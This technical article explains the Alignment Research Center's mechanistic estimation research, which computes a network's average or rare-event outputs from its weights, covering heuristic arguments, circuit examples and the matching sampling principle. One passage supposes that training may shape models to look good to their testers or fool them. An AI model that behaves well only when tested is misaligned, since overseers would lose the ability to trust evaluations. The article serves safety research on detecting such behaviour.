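# Mechanistic estimation: predicting what a neural network does from its weights, without running it

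## What it means to estimate a network's behaviour without running it

Mechanistic estimation is a research programme in AI safety and machine learning theory that aims to compute properties of a neural network, such as its average output or the chance of a rare output, by reasoning from the network's weights instead of running it on sampled inputs. Most of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. The programme borrows from the informal arguments number theorists use to guess at answers they cannot prove, from methods for tracking uncertainty through a calculation, and from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It has strong results for networks with random weights, as they stand before training begins, but few for the trained networks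 that people use.

### The quantity to estimate

A neural network is a function of two things. The weights, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the input x is whatever someone feeds in. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest designs, the computation alternates between two steps: multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then apply a fixed "activation function" φ to each entry of the result. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With two hidden layers the whole network is

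M(θ, x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ together make up θ. One evaluation of this formula on one input is a forward pass.

Now hold θ fixed and let x vary at random according to some input distribution. The output varies too, and the target quantity is its average over the inputs:

μ = E[M(θ, x)].

If the last step of the computation turns the output into an error score, μ is the expected loss, which training is designed to lower. If the last step gives 1 when some event happens and 0 when it does not, μ is the probability of the event. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman and colleagues imagine a safety use of this second kind, in which a "catastrophe detector" takes a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. The model and detector together form one function, whose average is the probability of catastrophe.

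The theory uses simple input distributions, usually Gaussian noise or uniformly random bit strings. Real inputs have far more structure. One way to add some of it is to put a generative model in front of the network, so that random noise is turned into, say, a picture of an animal before the network classifies it. The two models together can then be treated as a single function of random noise.

### Monte Carlo sampling and its error

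The standard way to estimate μ is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N inputs independently, running the network on each, and averaging the N outputs. The variance σ² of a single output is the average squared difference between M(θ, x) and μ. Averaging N independent outputs divides this variance by N, so the estimate's mean squared error (MSE), its average squared difference from μ, is σ²/N.

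Dividing by σ² removes the network's scale and leaves exactly 1/N. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report their results in this variance-normalized unit in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A method that scores 1/5,000 is as accurate as sampling with 5,000 forward passes.

Sampling is a hard baseline to beat. Its mean squared error falls as 1/N for any network with finite variance, at any depth, and it requires no understanding of the weights. But the typical error shrinks only as 1/√N, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. In an example from ARC, a circuit outputs 0 or 1 with an average of about 0.49, where a crude argument would give 0.5. A single output has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so after 10,000 runs the typical error is down to 0.005, and the gap of 0.01 begins to stand out from the noise.

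Sampling is much less accurate for rare events. If an event has probability p, the variance of a single output is p(1 − p), which is nearly p, so the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. This relative error is about 10 per cent when p = 100/N, but when p = 1/N the error is as large as p itself. Guessing zero without running the network also gives an error of p. Below a probability of about 1/N, sampling therefore has a larger mean squared error than guessing zero, as Wu and colleagues point out.

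If an event has a probability p of one in ten billion and a tester runs the network a billion times, then about nine times out of ten the tester will see nothing and report zero. Otherwise, the event will usually appear once, and the tester's estimate will be ten times too high. After a billion runs without the event, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about three in a billion, but can't tell whether it is one in ten billion or one in 10¹⁸. Such small probabilities matter because they can rise a great deal when the inputs change, as Hilton explained in *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on ARC's work.

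### Solving instead of sampling

Wu and colleagues explain mechanistic estimation by comparing two ways to compute an integral, since an average over a continuous distribution is an integral. To find the area under x² between 0 and 1, one can pick random points in the unit square and count the fraction that land below the curve, or one can work out the antiderivative and get 1/3.

The second route works for a single neuron. Let the coordinates of x be independent standard Gaussians, and let the neuron compute ReLU(w·x), where w is its list of weights. Then w·x is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation |w|, the length of w. The average output is an integral over the positive half of a bell curve, which equals |w|/√(2π), or about 0.4|w|. This gives the average exactly from the weights, whereas an estimate from ten thousand samples would have a typical error of about 1.5 per cent.

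Adding a second layer soon makes the exact integral intractable, because that layer's inputs are the outputs of the first, which are no longer Gaussian or independent. The hope is to find an approximation from the weights that takes less compute than sampling for the same accuracy, much as a few terms of a fast-converging series can approximate an integral with no closed form. Integrating also requires a formal description of the input distribution and the loss, which exists for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics but not for the text that users type into a chatbot.

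An example from ARC shows how knowing the structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the catastrophe detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so a direct estimate needs roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million samples each, and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in total. These figures are only orders of magnitude. A million samples give on average one hit per condition, and a careful tester would want a hundred, which would take 300 million samples in total, compared with 10²⁰ for a direct estimate of similar quality.

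The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A weaker dependence that raised the true chance to 10⁻¹² would almost certainly not show up in a billion samples, so independence has to be established by examining the network's internals. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects real networks to contain structure too intricate for a person to follow. An algorithm would use the explanation of that structure, which ARC calls advice, so people would not need to be able to read it.

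### Deduction and induction

In the three-conditions example, the multiplication is deduced from structure, but the three factors still come from sampling. ARC reserves the word "mechanistic" for estimates that are entirely deductive. Sampling is inductive because someone who sees a hundred large outputs assumes that whatever made them large also acts on the other inputs, without finding out what it was. Hilton describes the mechanistic requirement as a ban on carrying a finding over from one input to another without giving the reason it carries over.

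ARC illustrates the difference with a function on strings of n bits, of which there are 2ⁿ. Suppose an estimator starts with a simple argument that the average output is 0 and has no other information about the function's structure. It then runs the function on a hundred inputs, and every output is 1. Monte Carlo sampling on the same inputs gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred tested inputs contribute 1 each and the other 2ⁿ − 100 keep their earlier estimate of 0. For n = 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

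This looks perverse, and if the function does return 1 everywhere, the estimate is badly wrong where sampling would be right. ARC accepts this, and its researchers believe that a function which always returns 1 has some short explanation for doing so, and that an estimator can properly answer 1 only if it has that explanation. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns whether good enough explanations always exist. Until someone finds them, the ban makes estimates less accurate, and nobody has found them for trained networks of any size.

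The way a network is trained might justify the extra difficulty of estimating its behaviour without running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues that training has optimized a model's weights to look good to the people who test it, and quite possibly to fool them. If so, good behaviour on tested inputs is weak evidence about behaviour on untested ones. The post also rules out sampling as a way to study the parts of a network. Two neurons whose activations are correlated across a hundred samples need not be correlated in general, even when the samples come from a mechanistically calculated description of an earlier layer.

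ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method is whether it avoids random sampling, but an estimator may still choose at random which cases to examine, so long as it does not treat them as representative of the rest. In ARC's example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of a thousand randomly chosen numbers add up to 30. Sampling divides 30 by a thousand and gives 0.03. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the scores balance out and that one number's score gives no information about another's, so it expects the unchecked scores to add up to zero. It therefore divides 30 by 2³⁰ and gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

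The mechanistic estimate is more accurate here because the true average is very close to zero. But its advantage depends on the two assumptions, and only the first has been proved. The post concedes that such an estimator can perform terribly when its assumptions fail. ARC holds that some further argument would then explain the failure and could be added to the estimator.

ARC openly acknowledges that none of this is a formal definition. Hilton reports that within ARC there are very few edge cases left, but that an outsider could not yet check whether a method qualifies. The lack of a formal definition does little harm for a particular algorithm that never draws a sample, but it matters more for a general claim that mechanistic estimators exist for every network, because that claim is only as precise as the meaning of "mechanistic".

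### One network or an average over many

μ is an average over inputs for one fixed set of weights. Much of the theory of wide neural networks instead holds an input fixed and averages over random draws of the weights to study how the output varies. Statistical physicists call the first kind of average "quenched" and the second "annealed".

A network with one hidden layer shows the difference between averaging over random weights and averaging over inputs to one fixed network. Let its output be the sum of vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) over the hidden neurons, with every weight drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. Flipping the sign of all the output weights vᵢ gives an equally likely network with the opposite output, so the average over weights is exactly zero for every input. For a single network with fixed weights, the formula for one neuron gives an average output over standard Gaussian inputs equal to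 the sum of vᵢ|wᵢ|/√(2π). This is almost never zero, and finding it requires either using those weights or sampling the network's outputs.

Wu and colleagues also draw their weights at random, but they estimate each network's own average output and compare it with the true value before averaging the squared error over many networks. Their estimator is deterministic, so the "mean" in "mean squared error" refers to this average over networks. For the true value, they used the average over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) sampled inputs. A good score on this test shows that the estimator works well on typical random networks. Trained networks are far from typical because gradient descent selected their weights for what they do. Hilton expected them to be much harder for this reason, since an estimator has to find and use the structure that training created.

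### From 2022 to 2026

ARC sought deductive estimates well before it thought of competing with sampling. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, published *Formalizing the presumption of independence* with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. Presuming independence means treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to relate them. The three researchers asked whether a general framework for such estimates exists, and they called the estimates "heuristic", where ARC now prefers "mechanistic".

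For the next few years ARC had no agreed standard for when an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the standard of matching or beating the accuracy of Monte Carlo sampling for the same computing time. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues reported meeting this standard for wide MLPs with random weights, and gave both proofs and experiments.

Later in 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano had been technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers, including him. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says the programme depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that the first is true, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives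 less than even odds to the second, that people can find such explanations for neural networks without using much more compute than training them takes. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

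## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Number theorists are often confident of answers that nobody can prove. For instance, they believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and they can estimate how many of these "twin primes" lie below any large number N. ARC's estimates for neural networks grew out of this style of reasoning.

### Counting twin primes

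By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. But if we don't know how the two events are related, we can presume they are independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives an estimate of 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N.

This default, called the presumption of independence, is to estimate the average of two quantities' product as the product of their averages unless there is a reason to think the quantities are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form.

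The default estimate for twin primes needs a small correction because x and x + 2 are not independent. If they were, both would be odd a quarter of the time. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd half the time and the estimate should double. For divisibility by 3, independence gives a chance of (2/3)² = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple. The true chance is 1/3, because x has to avoid two of the three possible remainders, so the estimate should be multiplied by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16 and the prime 7 a factor of 35/36. The factors for all primes multiply the original estimate by about 1.32. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N. It agrees with the counts so far, but nobody has proved it.

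The estimate can be wrong by chance or because of a relation that nobody has noticed yet, and a heuristic probability accounts only for chance. As an example of chance error, the uncorrected method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The second kind of error occurs if the same first step is applied to x and x + 1. It again predicts N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

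Ignoring relations between constraints can make an estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose nine blocks are already correct, and treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Most of the gap comes from relations between neighbouring rows, because in a band of three correct blocks, two correct rows force the third to be correct. Counting the valid bands exactly, and treating only the six bands (three across, three down) as independent, gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.2 per cent of the true number.

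Accounting for one more fact can reverse a heuristic estimate, as Fermat's last theorem illustrates. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, Christiano and colleagues first estimate a 2.8 per cent chance that any solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3 per cent, allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4 per cent, and two further corrections raise it to 2.2 per cent. For a³ + b³ = c³, the same method predicts that solutions almost surely exist, but there are none. The estimate leaves out an algebraic identity that turns one solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

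### What a heuristic estimator should do

Mathematicians use judgement to decide which corrections to accept. Christiano and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could do this, much as a proof verifier checks proofs. A verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof establishes the statement. A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression Y for some number and a set Π of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). Neither program searches for arguments itself. But a verifier needs only one valid proof, while the estimator has to combine arguments that may conflict, and it returns a number even when it is given no arguments.

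The 2022 paper lists six properties that such an estimator should have:

- *Constants.* The estimate of a fixed number c is c.
- *Linearity.* The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- *Respect for proofs.* Given a proof that Y is at least zero, some matching argument keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments come with it.
- *Irrelevant arguments.* An argument with no bearing on Y leaves the estimate unchanged.
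- *Repetition and order.* Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing.
- *Presumption of independence.* If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined "no bearing" or "relates". The others rule out some natural ideas. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B be bits with definitions too complicated to prove anything about. The estimator returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2, so the estimator violates linearity.

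Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also wanted an estimator to accept the good informal arguments that mathematicians already use and reject spurious ones. They proposed to judge candidates on a private set of held-out examples, since anyone could hard-code the right answers to a fixed list.

### Two gates that share an input

They suggested Boolean circuits, which combine bits through logical gates, as a simple test case. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the input bits are random. The simplest method, mean propagation, gives each input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, then calculates the same probability for each gate's output in order, treating the gate's two inputs as independent.

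Take three input bits z₁, z₂ and z₃, and these gates (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1):

u = z₁ OR z₂, v = z₂ OR z₃, h = z₁ XOR z₃,

A = u AND h, B = v AND h, output = A XOR B.

This circuit computes the same function as the illustration in the 2022 paper and gives the same numbers. Mean propagation assigns 3/4 to u and v, 1/2 to h, and 3/8 to A and B. The output is 1 when one of A and B is 1 and the other is 0, so the estimate is 2 × (3/8) × (5/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. Only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), produce a 1, so the exact value is 1/4.

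The probabilities of A and B are both correct, so the whole error comes from treating A and B as independent when they share the input h. The chance of a 1 at the output is P(A) + P(B) − 2P(A and B). Mean propagation puts P(A and B) at 9/64, but the true value is 16/64. The difference, 7/64, is the covariance of A and B. Subtracting it twice from the estimate of 30/64 gives the correct answer, 16/64.

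An estimator has to work out that covariance from the wiring, and a partial account of the wiring gives a different figure at each stage:

| Relations taken into account | P(A and B) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 0.469 |
| A and B share h | 9/32 | 0.188 |
| u and v also share z₂ | 5/16 | 0.125 |
| When h is 1, u and v are both 1 only if z₂ is 1 | 1/4 | 0.250 |

Every line adds a true fact, yet the third estimate is worse than the second.

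The same methods apply to circuits that add and multiply real numbers, which are closer to neural networks. When z is a standard Gaussian, mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0, although it is 1. Covariance propagation corrects this by tracking the covariance of every pair of values in the circuit. Carrying covariances through a multiplication depends on how three values interact, which the method approximates by treating them as jointly Gaussian. For a circuit with n gates, it tracks about n² pairs. A faster version takes a heuristic argument, which is a list of the pairs whose relations matter, and sets all other covariances to zero.

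Setting unlisted covariances to zero can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If the covariance of X and Z is unlisted and so set to zero, the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

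Christiano and colleagues found no efficient repair of this kind for relations among many variables. Their most general candidate, cumulant propagation, extends the method to such relations and fails only one of the six requirements, respect for proofs. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would discard the information behind it, and a simple version of that fix also violates linearity.

### Unpredictable errors

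Two years later Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before any calculation, the estimate for each digit is the average, 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which returns it to 90. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Before the first calculation, though, there is no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall.

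In probability theory this is the law of iterated expectations: today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation. The version for estimators, called iterated estimation, says that for any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ drawn from it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A companion property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to give a correlation of zero between the error in one estimate and any estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of the second estimate would improve the first.

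Both properties are hard to use because they concern what an estimator outputs when its input is a description of itself. A program could satisfy iterated estimation simply by recognizing expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning the required answer. The properties are also little help in deciding how the estimator should treat simple expressions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average. They called an estimator accurate if, over some distribution of expressions Y, its error Y − G(Y | Π) is uncorrelated with each of a chosen set of predictors. They tested this definition on the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. That average is a sum over all the ways to pair up the variables, with one product of covariances for each pairing. Twenty variables have about 650 million pairings. Some large subsets of the sum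 are easy to add up, but computing an accurate linear combination of these partial sums is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They conjectured that computing any accurate estimator, linear or not, is intractable. Approximate accuracy is achievable under extra assumptions, and they left the general case open.

A second test used the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and column. Linear regression gave an accurate way to combine three simple estimates of the permanent, but the result could be negative for a matrix with no negative entries. After these two cases, the researchers gave up on accuracy as the formal version of the principle and did not find another.

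### Modelling one layer at a time

By then ARC had largely turned from general requirements to a more concrete task, modelling the activations inside a network. Wu defined a family of methods for this called deduction-projection estimators. They start with a class of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and use one of them to describe the network's input. The deduction step works out how one layer changes this distribution. The result is usually too complicated to carry forward, so the projection step replaces it with the nearest member of the simple class, for instance the Gaussian with the same means and covariances. The two steps repeat until the last layer, and the estimate is taken from the distribution there.

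Applying two ReLUs in a row shows where the error comes from. Let the input z be a standard Gaussian. After the first ReLU, the mean is 0.399 and the variance is 0.341, both exact. Projection replaces this distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and about a quarter of that Gaussian lies below zero. The first ReLU's true output is never negative, so a second ReLU should leave the mean unchanged. Applied to the Gaussian, however, the second ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the estimated mean to 0.485, about a fifth too high. In a wide network the error is usually smaller, because each neuron adds up many values from the previous layer, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian.

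Projection plays the role that the presumption of independence played for twin primes, discarding every relation that the simple class cannot represent. A richer class keeps more relations but requires more compute. Wu concedes that these estimates often come without provable error bounds, but they don't require a person to interpret the activations, and they can serve as a training objective in place of the usual loss.

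### Why each checked case counts only for itself

Checking particular cases changes a deductive estimate very little. In an example by Michael Winer from the Alignment Research Center, the task is to estimate the average of the Liouville function λ(i) for i up to 2³⁰. The function is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number. The starting estimate for every term is zero. Checking one number replaces one of those zeros with +1 or −1, so the estimated average moves by 1/2³⁰. After m checks, the estimate is the sum of the checked values divided by 2³⁰. Sampling divides by m instead, which amounts to filling in every unchecked term with the average of the checked ones.

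If the values behave like independent coin flips, their total will typically have a magnitude of around 2¹⁵, or 33,000, and their average a magnitude of around 0.00003. Guessing zero without checking any values is therefore off by about 0.00003, while averaging a thousand samples gives a typical error of 0.03. Sampling would need about a billion draws to be as accurate as guessing zero.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the total grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of terms, as it would for coin flips. According to ARC's post, the hypothesis would also imply the unproven assumption that the values are unrelated, but this is too strong, because full independence requires more than a limit on how fast the total grows.

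The deductive estimate fails if we make a small change to the problem, replacing the score λ(i) with λ(i) × λ(4i), and presume that the two factors are independent. The starting estimate is again zero, and a thousand checks, all of which come out at +1, raise it to only one in a million. Sampling immediately gives the right answer, 1. The deductive estimate misses a one-line argument that λ(i) and λ(4i) are always equal, because multiplying by 4 adds two prime factors, which never changes whether the number of prime factors is even. ARC believes that every such failure has a reason, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. The reason may be longer or harder to find than in this example.

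In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand consistent samples are often more convincing than a heuristic argument, but they object that sampling does not explain the cause of the pattern. Sampling would give the same answer if someone had scrambled the circuit beyond recognition without changing its outputs, so that answer cannot depend on how the circuit works. Replacing the random draws with a fixed list of inputs generated by a complicated formula yields the same kind of evidence.

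### Arguments chosen to mislead

A proof is equally good whoever supplies it, but a person who chooses which true facts to include in a heuristic argument can steer its estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. Proving that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof, though valid, increases the error from 1 to 2.

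For the Liouville average, the small weight on each case limits the harm. Revealing a thousand values, all +1, moves the deductive estimate by one millionth, while someone who mistook those values for a random sample would conclude that the average is 1. Moving the deductive estimate far would require revealing hundreds of millions of values.

Selectively revealing terms can distort other sums much more. One example, from an appendix to the 2022 paper, is the infinite sum of f(k)/kˢ, where each f(k) is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and s lies between 1/2 and 1. For almost every choice of signs the sum is finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. One person can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by revealing only positive terms, and another can then push it as low as they like by revealing negative ones. In a finite sum of n terms, selective choice can produce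 an error of about √n times the sum's standard deviation, which is a factor of about a thousand for a million terms.

Letting two opponents take turns does not solve the problem. Suppose f(k) equals 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average is still zero. The person arguing for a large sum raises the estimate by 2 with each argument, while the opponent lowers it by only 1, so the estimate goes to infinity. Provable bounds on the quantity do not help either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, for which a selective arguer can keep moving the estimate back and forth between values near −1 and near 1 forever.

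They offer two replies. First, a heuristic estimate is still a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. If somebody has, the user should also account for how the arguments were selected, and that reasoning happens outside the estimator. Second, the problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities. For a well-behaved quantity, there should be an argument strong enough that further arguments, even misleading ones, don't shift the estimate much. The number of twin primes looks like such a case, since any large revision would be a major discovery in number theory.

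The second reply matters most, and it is a conjecture drawn from examples. Christiano and colleagues have no definition of "badly behaved", and they say that if selective arguments could distort estimates of arbitrary quantities, the whole project would be in question. One partial defence is to penalise explanations for their length, since a misleading argument usually needs many separate facts, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough.

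The first reply is hard to apply to neural networks because an automated search would have to find the arguments. A search that scores arguments by how low they make the estimated risk would select for misleading ones, and the 2022 framework has no way to correct for that.

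## The matching sampling principle

The six requirements of 2022 describe how an estimator should combine arguments, but not how accurate its answers should be. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center proposed a standard for accuracy, the matching sampling principle (MSP). The MSP is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as Monte Carlo sampling with the same computing time.

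### The first version

Let M_θ be a function that takes n random bits and returns a number. M stands for the architecture, which is the fixed layout of the computation, and θ for the weights. The estimator G receives the weights, a piece of advice π and a tolerance ε, which sets how precise the answer must be. In its first version, the principle is that:

- for every architecture M there is an estimator G,
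- such that for every setting of the weights θ there is advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ,
- such that for every ε > 0, G is mechanistic, runs in at most a constant times the time of 1/ε² forward passes, and satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²σ².

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the output over random inputs. Averaging the output over N = 1/ε² random inputs gives a mean squared error of exactly ε²σ². If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 forward passes, and its error must be at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

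The estimator comes before the weights in the statement, so a single algorithm has to handle every setting of the weights. The advice can depend on the weights but not on ε, so the same advice has to work for both rough and precise estimates. Very small values of ε are easy, because once 1/ε² reaches 2ⁿ, the estimator has time to run the function on all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs and calculate the exact average.

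ARC gives two reasons for limiting the length of the advice. It wants to learn the advice alongside the weights, so updating the two should take about the same amount of compute. It also thinks that any object's structure has a compact description, because structure that took far more space to describe than the object itself would be an outrageous coincidence.

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be nearly trivial, because sampling itself meets the conditions on time and accuracy, at least on average over its random draws. ARC has not formally defined the term, which makes the general conjecture almost impossible to refute. A critic would have to show that every mechanistic estimator fails on some architecture, without knowing exactly which algorithms are mechanistic.

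### Why the advice needs a random context

The first version also has a trivial solution, in which the advice contains the value of μ and the estimator outputs it. This is short, fast and perfectly accurate, but it explains nothing about the network.

ARC's repair is to give the function a second input, c, called the context. The advice has to be ready before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the average output for that particular c. Writing μ(c) and σ²(c) for the mean and variance of M_θ(c, x) over random x, the accuracy condition becomes

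E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[σ²(c)].

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, and no advice of reasonable length can list them. For example, c might be a question to a chatbot, x the random numbers that select the words of its reply, and the output a grade for the reply. The advice would then have to help the estimator predict the average grade for a question that nobody considered when preparing the advice.

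The loophole remains if the context is only ten bits, because a table of 1,024 answers fits easily into the advice for a network with millions of weights. The conjecture covers every architecture, so a table can't satisfy it in general, but success on an architecture with few contexts would be weak evidence for it.

The condition averages over c because requiring accuracy for every c would be too strict. A context c might encode a computer program, which M_θ then runs on x. Since the advice cannot depend on c, the estimator would have to estimate accurately for even the hardest such program, with no explanation of it.

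ARC endorses this repaired version. In an important special case, θ is empty and c holds everything that varies, so there is nothing for the advice to explain. The principle then requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling on average over random instances. This case includes wide random MLPs, where c is the network's weights, and the random halfspaces and permanents in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. All of ARC's firm results are average-case results of this kind. Even for random MLPs, Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as ε shrinks while the width stays fixed.

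### Explaining a network while it trains

The endorsed version claims only that good advice exists and gives no way to find it, so ARC adds a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step, and produces the weights T(s). ARC conjectures that every such T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs in at most a constant times T's running time, and produces the advice E(s). With this advice, the estimator's squared error must match that of sampling on average over both c and s.

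Since E has the same seed, it can retrace every step of training and add to the explanation whenever training adds structure to the weights. If E takes as long as T, the total running time doubles. ARC describes this as an alignment tax (the extra resources needed to make a system safe) of 100 per cent, and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

If T and E both have unlimited computing time, T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice, which recovers the endorsed version. ARC expects the same to hold under any limit on time or memory that applies equally to both. Wu and colleagues adopt a similar condition in their 2026 paper, conjecturing that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if the method has access to the training trajectory or to whatever other process selected the weights.

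### A circuit that averages 0.49

ARC's case for the principle starts with the circuit from the first section, which has 100 input bits and outputs 1 about 49 per cent of the time, where a crude argument gives 50. If its 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within 10⁻¹⁵ of one half, so a gap of 0.01 cannot be luck. Sampling detects the gap after about 10,000 runs. A mechanistic estimator can match sampling only if it can find the cause of the gap. ARC considers two kinds of cause.

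First, different parts of the circuit may share inputs, which made mean propagation inaccurate for the three-input circuit in the previous section. If shared inputs cause the gap, the advice can list them, and the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

Second, perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. The circuit then has 1,024 distinct cases. In 1,024 coin flips, the number of heads is typically within 16 of 512, so 502 ones, or 49 per cent, is not unusual, and the gap from one half has no further explanation. The advice needs to include only the fact that the first ten bits matter. The estimator can then use its running time to check the cases one by one, counting each unchecked case as one half.

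For circuits of this second kind, with coin-flip outputs on the 1,024 cases, the typical errors are:

| Runs of the circuit | Sampling | Checking cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

Checking cases always gives a smaller typical error than sampling, but the advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where the error is half as large. Sampling could match that accuracy with four times as many runs, and constant factors in running time don't count under the principle. ARC claims only that mechanistic estimation matches sampling in general because of situations like this one, where the remaining uncertainty has no pattern and the budget covers a good share of it.

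The margin is much larger when there is more structure to use. If the circuit's last step XORed its result with an input bit that appears nowhere else, the average would be exactly one half, and an estimator given that fact wouldn't need to run the circuit. ARC expects trained networks to have a lot of structure, and hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would easily beat sampling on trained ones. The principle doesn't guarantee this, because an estimator could satisfy it while doing no better than sampling on any trained network.

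### Coincidences and reasons

The argument about the circuit goes from "this cannot be luck" to "there is a reason for it". In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman traces this step to the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers. Gowers's no-coincidence principle says that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, they would expect to find an explanation.

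The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. This pattern, called Chebyshev's bias, has a convincing heuristic explanation, but the only known proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

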